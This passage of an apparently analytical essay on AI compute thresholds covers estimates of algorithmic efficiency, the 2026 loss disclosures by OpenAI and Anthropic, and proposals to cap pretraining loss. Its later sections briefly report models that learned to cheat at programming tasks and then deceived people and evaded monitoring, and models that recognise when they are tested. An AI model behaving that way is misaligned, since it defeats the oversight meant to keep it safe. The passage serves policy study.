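Defenders of compute thresholds can also draw support from these experiments. If the most valuable improvements help mainly in large training runs, better methods widen the gap between the largest developers and everyone else. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made training at the frontier tens of thousands of times more efficient, but perhaps only about twenty times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the gain from better chips over the same period. If these figures are right, the number of operations is still a good way to identify the most capable models, and efficiency gains measured at the frontier exaggerate how quickly a small developer could catch up.

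A ban that caps training compute could also slow research into algorithms, because improvements that help only at large scale are hard to discover without large experiments, and some may even look harmful in small ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cap would partly serve the same purpose as the separate research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

How much this reply helps depends on what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover the leading developers only needs to rank them, and compute can do that even as methods improve. If a threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, it doesn't help that the leaders gain most. A model trained just below 10^25 FLOP used several hundred times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 3,360, so its developer would benefit from nearly all the same improvements as a competitor just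 above the threshold.

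## Efficiency gains estimated from released models

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change in method, but only in models far smaller than the ones lawmakers worry about. Outside researchers use released models to estimate how fast methods improve at full scale. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training compute.

They use these data in two ways. One is to fit a formula that predicts a model's ability from its compute and date. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, they attribute the difference to better methods. The other is to pick a score and measure how fast the least compute used to reach it falls over time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who has led several of these studies, finds that the published rates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error.

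### The threefold estimate

For some time the standard figure was roughly threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured ability by loss, on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Their formula is the Chinchilla scaling law, except that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

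L = A / (N e^(gY))^α + B / (D e^(hY))^β.

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve. The paper omits the unavoidable error E because its data were too noisy to estimate it. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In the paper's preferred version of the formula, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, which is growth by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, per year. The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly growth by a factor of about 6 down to 1.8. A later calculation with updated data widened the range for yearly growth to a factor of between 1.5 and 64.

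Part of the problem is that compute grew while methods improved. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this growth produced much of the measured progress, because some old inventions give larger gains at larger scale. A formula in which efficiency depends only on the date can't separate this effect from a steady supply of new inventions.

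Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more awkward problem. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. In fact, methods vary, and developers choose their budgets knowing how good their own methods are. If developers with weak methods buy extra data to keep up, their models will combine a lot of data with ordinary results, so the fit will underestimate how much data help and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the error is reversed.

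Whitfill roughly estimates the size of the error by comparing two values of β, the exponent for data. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to released models. The estimated rate of progress is the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If the same correction applied to the whole efficiency gain, it would fall from 2.7 times a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the exponents may differ for other reasons, such as the small size of many older models. Ho still calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own estimate.

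### A common scale for ability

Loss in predicting text misses most of what developers now add after pretraining, so newer estimates use benchmarks. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks in the way that examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

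1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very low nor very high. Since November 2026 it has used a Bayesian method, which gives each score a range of plausible values.

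The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a stretched or shifted scale would fit the benchmark results equally well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which places it above earlier models but does not show that it differs from them in kind.

A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics version of the index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. If a legislature is worried about one dangerous skill, the general index may be a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for that skill is falling.

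The index involves no assumptions about compute or release dates, which makes it well suited to testing how ability depends on either.

### Families of models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this dependence with their own simpler scale in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together accounted for about 97%.

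Within each family, the main average rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = θ log C + ν.

The line differed from family to family. But once Ruan and colleagues knew a model's general abilities, they could predict its results on harder tasks without knowing which family it came from. Families therefore seem to differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. This is why one can restate any model's ability as the compute that a model from a reference family, such as Meta's Llama 2, would need to match it. Their fitted lines for the main average give these equivalents:

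A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10^23 FLOP is about as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while an OPT model trained with the same compute is about as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with only 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

So the same count of operations bought about nine times as much in one family as in the other. (The OPT figure extends the Llama 2 line a little below its smallest model, and both figures are for models before any later training.)

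In a formula for a critical amount of compute, θ and ν would play the role that composition plays in Chandrasekhar's formula. An astronomer can calculate mu_e for a new composition by counting protons and neutrons, but nobody knows θ and ν for a new model family until a developer has trained several of its models.

### Rates from benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, used a similar straight line to estimate the rate of progress. They wrote a model's ability as

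C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within families, where methods stay the same, and then measured how fast b rose among the best models of each period. With an average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls each year by a factor of

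e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Only three families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta and with four models each. They give very different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

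A low k means that extra compute helps little, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k, and they trust its result less than the others. Still, the rate estimated from the Llama 3.1 models alone is five times the rate estimated from Llama 2 alone.

Other measures of ability give rates close to the older figure. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares this horizon with compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and estimates an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about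 3, and cheaper hardware and competition contributed the rest.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares two of these threefold figures with a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the study of 231 models concerns the cost of training a model to predict text, while *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running one. A method could easily make models cheaper to run without making them cheaper to train.

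### Catching up with an existing model

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also led the draft treaty with its ban above 10^24 FLOP. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute that had yet reached each of a series of scores. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates from Epoch AI. Here are some of the results:

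| Score reached | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |

The median across all scores was 16 times a year. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the scores that seemed better supported. It came to 57 times a year, which appears as 60 in the title.

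The safer of the two figures is 16. The average depends heavily on the score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less compute, and Scher agrees that nobody made a tenfold advance in that week. Recalculating with the same weights but without this score lowers the average from 57 to about 25. Leaving out the score of 25 as well lowers it to 17.

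Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, criticized the method in the comments but accepted that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress. Shah thought 16 to 60 times was too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Their forecasts for the year from September 2025 were similar. Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

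Scher says the method measures catch-up, meaning how much compute others need to match an ability once some developer has reached it. Progress at the frontier is harder to define, because it depends on how much compute today's best model would have needed with older methods. Nobody has trained such a model with those methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is possible, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can train on text from the leader's model. The rate at the frontier matters for a law meant to delay the first dangerous model, while the rate of catching up matters for a law meant to stop such models from spreading.

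### Data, distillation and time to think

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Ho doubts that new algorithms explain most of this gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient, and their designs do not look different enough to explain that.

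Better training data may explain much of the rest. Developers once used barely filtered web pages, but now they select their text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on it. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by old inventions becoming more effective at larger scale. If he is right about data, a treaty that restricted only algorithm research would leave much of the decline in required compute unaffected.

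Distillation makes the accounting even harder. The *Rosetta Stone* study tried to leave out distilled models because some of the compute behind them went into the teacher. Scher kept them in because a developer who is catching up can use whatever models already exist. Both choices suit their purposes, but developers often do not reveal whether they distilled a model, so neither study can apply its choice reliably.

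Models that reason at length raise a similar difficulty. As a check on the 60-fold figure, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. That corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers, and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run despite being smaller. Without reasoning or other later training, the two models performed very similarly. Some of the gain in the full comparison therefore came from moving operations from training to use.

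A more recent estimate is lower than Ho's. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier results, mainly to estimate how fast models become cheaper to run, and arrives at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The purpose is to find out whether AI research could feed itself. Research staff at the leading companies grew at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year and efficiency at 0.92, so the ratio r is

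0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

That is barely above the critical value of 1, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, where acceleration also required AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. The rate of efficiency gains contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. This poorly known rate therefore both makes a compute threshold go out of date and determines whether theory predicts a runaway.

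### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that a legislature sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because a model needs that much compute to acquire some dangerous ability. If methods keep improving at a steady rate, the compute needed for the same ability falls like this:

| Years after the law | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
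| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the compute needed to train a model with the ability falls below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within three years. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the training needs little more than 10^22 FLOP after three years, which is about where Scher's draft treaty would start to require approval. At 60-fold a year, a single A100 chip running at its rated speed could then do the training in about two and a half weeks.

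The last figure should not be taken as a forecast, because no series in Scher's data lasts three years and the fastest declines come from series of a year or less. In the best long series, which is for a score of 20, just below that of the original GPT-4, the compute needed fell about 150-fold in 28 months, or roughly 9-fold a year. This is much slower than 60-fold, but at that rate the requirement would still fall from 10^26 to below 2 × 10^23 FLOP in three years.

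The Chandrasekhar limit is only about 14% lower for a white dwarf made of iron than for one made of carbon. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls by that much in about seven weeks if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, and in under three weeks if it shrinks by a factor of 16. This decline has no known end point.

A legislature could schedule reductions in advance, but it would have to choose a rate. After three years, a threshold divided by 3 each year would be 8,000 times as high as one divided by 60 each year. The law would miss dangerous models if the schedule was too slow, and would soon cover university projects if it was too fast.

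The rate may also change. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon and in mathematics, but none on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. These rates measure improvement in ability, including the effects of larger budgets and longer reasoning, so they don't convert directly into efficiency. But a schedule based on progress before 2024 could easily have been too slow, at least for mathematics and programming.

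Peter Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and is not the Barnett of the Direct Approach, supports a ban on training above a compute threshold. In *The Closing Window*, he cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year and accepts that governments would have to lower the threshold whenever dangerous models became possible beneath it. They would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and he thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. Like Scher, he would therefore restrict research as well.

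### Secret compute

All these estimates depend on figures that the leading developers mostly don't publish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that data on training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Missing data can bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. For example, Scher's main analysis omits OpenAI's o1 because nobody had a good estimate of its training compute. o1 reached Grok 3's capability level before Grok 3 did, and may have used less compute. If it did, the analysis starts from too high a figure and overstates how quickly the compute needed for that level has fallen.

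Tracking the least compute also favours underestimates. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model is likely to set a record, whereas a model whose compute is overestimated usually won't. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave efficiency gains of around 200× a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Nor can better benchmarks solve the problem. In the formula C = k ln F + b, the benchmark scores give C. When F is secret, a high score may reflect a large budget or a good method, and the score alone can't tell them apart. Modest errors in F are enough to change the answer. Suppose two models with the same score came out a year apart:

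Outsiders estimate that the older model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the newer one 10^24, a tenfold efficiency gain. If the true figures are 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

Each estimate in this example is within a factor of two of the true value. Inferring the missing compute from a model's scores requires assuming how efficient its developer's methods are. The result would then be useless for measuring efficiency, because the measurement would only reproduce that assumption.

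## What developers disclosed in 2026 about compute and loss

In late 2026, within two weeks of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic published the kind of figures that outsiders had been trying to estimate. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released a loss curve and an upper bound on the compute used for most of its recent models. Neither company gave both the loss and the exact compute of any model, so outsiders still can't calculate how fast training is becoming more efficient. But the figures can be used to test the 10^26 cutoff, and they started a debate about whether to limit loss instead of compute.

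### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used much less. They include models that advanced the frontier of ability. On LessWrong, backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total covers later training as well as pretraining.

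A cutoff at 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss some of the strongest models of 2026. It would cover GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempt Claude models that are clearly more capable. McCandlish warned that the cutoff could miss capable models. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

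He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their figures. If he is right, a compute threshold restricts the developer with the best methods the least.

The statement gives no totals for individual models. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, a difference that matters to a legislature considering a lower cutoff, such as the 10^25 that Anthropic now recommends. "Most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well be above 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. If so, a rule that covers any developer with at least one model above that threshold would still have covered Anthropic, though a rule that covers only the models above it would have missed most of the company's releases.

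Nesov had guessed that training the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format, and notes that the format behind Anthropic's figure is unknown. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast. Two training runs with the same number of operations in different formats can therefore take very different amounts of chip time.

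The disclosure is also a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN cites Plan A, which would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that inspectors don't monitor become dangerous sooner. Nesov answers that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, another threefold gain would lower the requirement to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP within a year at the rates in the previous section.

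### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a program to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large amount of text. The two are equivalent because a program that can predict text can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss. He acknowledges that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models helps its competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

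OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own codebase. METR's analysis, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fits two straight lines to them:

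Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model whose loss is also on the chart.

Loss was nearly flat before the steep stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but nearly all the improvement came from later training and from reasoning at length.

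Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. It would show whether the recent fall came from larger training runs or better methods, which a legislature would need to know before adjusting a compute threshold.

### Why the slope changed

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One reason is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Developers have been putting more code into their training data, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

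There is some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of openly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses agreed closely. This doesn't rule out a distortion in OpenAI's own models, which Ivanov couldn't test.

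A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have affected the curve. OpenAI adopted one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o looks worse compared with GPT-4 than it was, which makes the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerates the later acceleration. But a switch made in 2024 can't explain why the loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

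The acceleration could also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, had plenty of chips, and applied the improvements it had accumulated. The line would then be steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should become less steep once OpenAI has caught up.

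Forecasts depend heavily on these explanations. Loss would take eight years to fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than 14 months at the later one.

Capability scores show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from a METR note, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas many benchmark scores come from models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. A model can therefore improve at single predictions without improving equally at using long outputs.

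Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise faster in 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

### The case for limiting loss

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,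 but*, quotes the passage and reports that several OpenAI employees quickly described it as less than a specific proposal.

Loss has an important advantage over compute, because more efficient pretraining does not get around a limit on it. Suppose that a model with a loss of 0.70 takes 10^26 FLOP to train:

After methods become three times as efficient, training a model to the same loss takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model falls below a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but still reaches a loss limit of 0.70.

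Loss comes closer than training compute to meeting the fourth condition for a derived limit, that ingenuity can't shift the number. Developers are constantly learning to do more with the same compute, and loss already reflects those improvements because it is a result of pretraining. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes gained abilities at the same loss, which supports the case for loss as long as the training data stay the same. Pachocki adds that loss would remain a common benchmark however much of the research AI systems did themselves.

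Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Models reach full marks on a benchmark, but they still fall short of the best possible prediction of text.

Loss is less convenient than compute for an official to use. A developer can calculate a planned run's compute from the size of the model and its training data. The developer can also forecast the loss with scaling laws, but confirming it requires access to the model and to test material that the developer hasn't trained on.

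### Progress that loss doesn't register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply on the same day as McCandlish's statement. He and McCandlish had led the 2020 study that found the smooth relation between loss and compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

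The first is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which is separate from Epoch AI's ECI. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, an article in Chinese, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
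|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Sonnet models followed the same pattern, improving from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A compute threshold could produce the same error, since GPT-4.5 was an unusually large run. But a compute total that covers later stages at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

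Ivanov estimated how much progress would get past a loss limit in this way. The data were 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. From each model's loss before later training and its release date, Ivanov predicted its score on the ECI. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so the ratio is

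6.9 / 13.3 = 52%,

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a permanent limit on loss would only about halve the speed of progress. At 6.9 points a year, models would take about three years to cover the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 without any improvement in loss.

Ivanov isn't sure that it carries over, especially once a limit is in force. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. They might then exceed 6.9 points a year, or reinforcement learning might soon stop producing gains without better models to start from.

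Kaplan counts this change in effort as another drawback because he considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage. In this stage, a model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers intended. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also mentions a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A loss limit could therefore slow the development of abilities and still make misbehaviour more likely. However, nobody has measured the size of this effect, and developers were already investing heavily in reinforcement learning without any limit.

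### Whose loss, on which text

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Kaplan warned that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The units differ because the tokenizers do. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200 nats:

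With 250 tokens, the loss per token is 200 / 250 = 0.80. With 320 tokens, it is 200 / 320 = 0.63.

The first model is still well above Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, and the second is already below it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The OpenAI employees who responded said that such an adjustment would not be hard, and Ivanov made one. Pachocki's window also contains 0.693, the loss at which a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. This value has no special meaning as a limit, because the same model would have a different loss per token with a different tokenizer.

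Choosing the test text is a harder problem, because a developer whose training data resemble it will get a lower loss than one with an equally able model trained on something else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models on a set of ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on one fixed dataset. They combined model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. In these experiments, better designs made training 3.7 times as efficient, while changes in data, which make losses hard to compare, made it 12 times as efficient.

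Kaplan's remaining drawback is that a developer can deliberately worsen its model's loss while barely reducing the model's abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

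A subtler version would work as well. If a model gives one correct token in every thousand a probability of e^(-100), these tokens alone add

100 / 1,000 = 0.1

to its average loss. That is more than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the break in February 2026.

An auditor would probably notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and use a little extra training to try to bring out hidden abilities. But some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor, such as when a developer starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

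### Choosing the limit

Even with these repairs, a regulator would not know where to set the limit. Pachocki's window comes from extrapolating recent progress, not from a theory that connects a loss of 0.70 with any particular ability. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky said of the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues found a loss threshold for some exam scores only by testing models that had already passed it.

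A loss limit would thus be an empirical threshold at best. It would be robust to improvements in pretraining, but ability at a given loss keeps rising, as Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year shows. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to keep tightening the limit, as they would with a compute threshold, though perhaps more slowly.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three relate more directly than loss to the dangers that worry him, above all AI that improves itself without human oversight, but they are harder to measure. A capability index has no natural unit, and a model may behave well when it recognises that its evasiveness is being tested. The speed-up of research is the most interesting of the three in theory because it bears on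 whether AI progress can be self-reinforcing. Self-reinforcing progress is the only process in AI for which theorists have found a real critical value. Kaplan would combine these measures with Dario Amodei's proposal that developers wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to build stronger ones.

Larsen and colleagues are more favourable to a loss limit. They consider a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and conclude that it would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They aren't much troubled that no one knows which loss is dangerous, because they think present safety measures are already inadequate and the time to slow down is now. The limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which they see as a reason to add further limits later. But they find it plausible that further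 training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

Their main reservation concerns improvements that developers discover but can't yet use. Under a compute cap, better algorithms keep making the permitted models stronger. Under a loss limit, developers can use better algorithms to reach the permitted loss more cheaply but not to go beyond it, so unused improvements accumulate. Suppose that efficiency rises tenfold, Ho's best guess for a year, while the limit is in force:

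When the limit ends, a developer with the same chips can train a model that would have needed ten times the compute a year earlier. This lowers the reducible loss by about a third in a single step, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

A thief or a developer that broke the agreement could make the same jump while everyone else still complied. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also raises this objection and would rather cap the compute available for research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe.

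Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay can still be worthwhile even if faster progress follows, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining algorithms, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

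## How lawmakers chose and revised their numbers

Limits on loss are still only proposals. The cutoffs that lawmakers have written for advanced models count operations, and the texts and drafting history show where the numbers came from. Four measures set the pattern for most of the others:

| Measure | Cutoff in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
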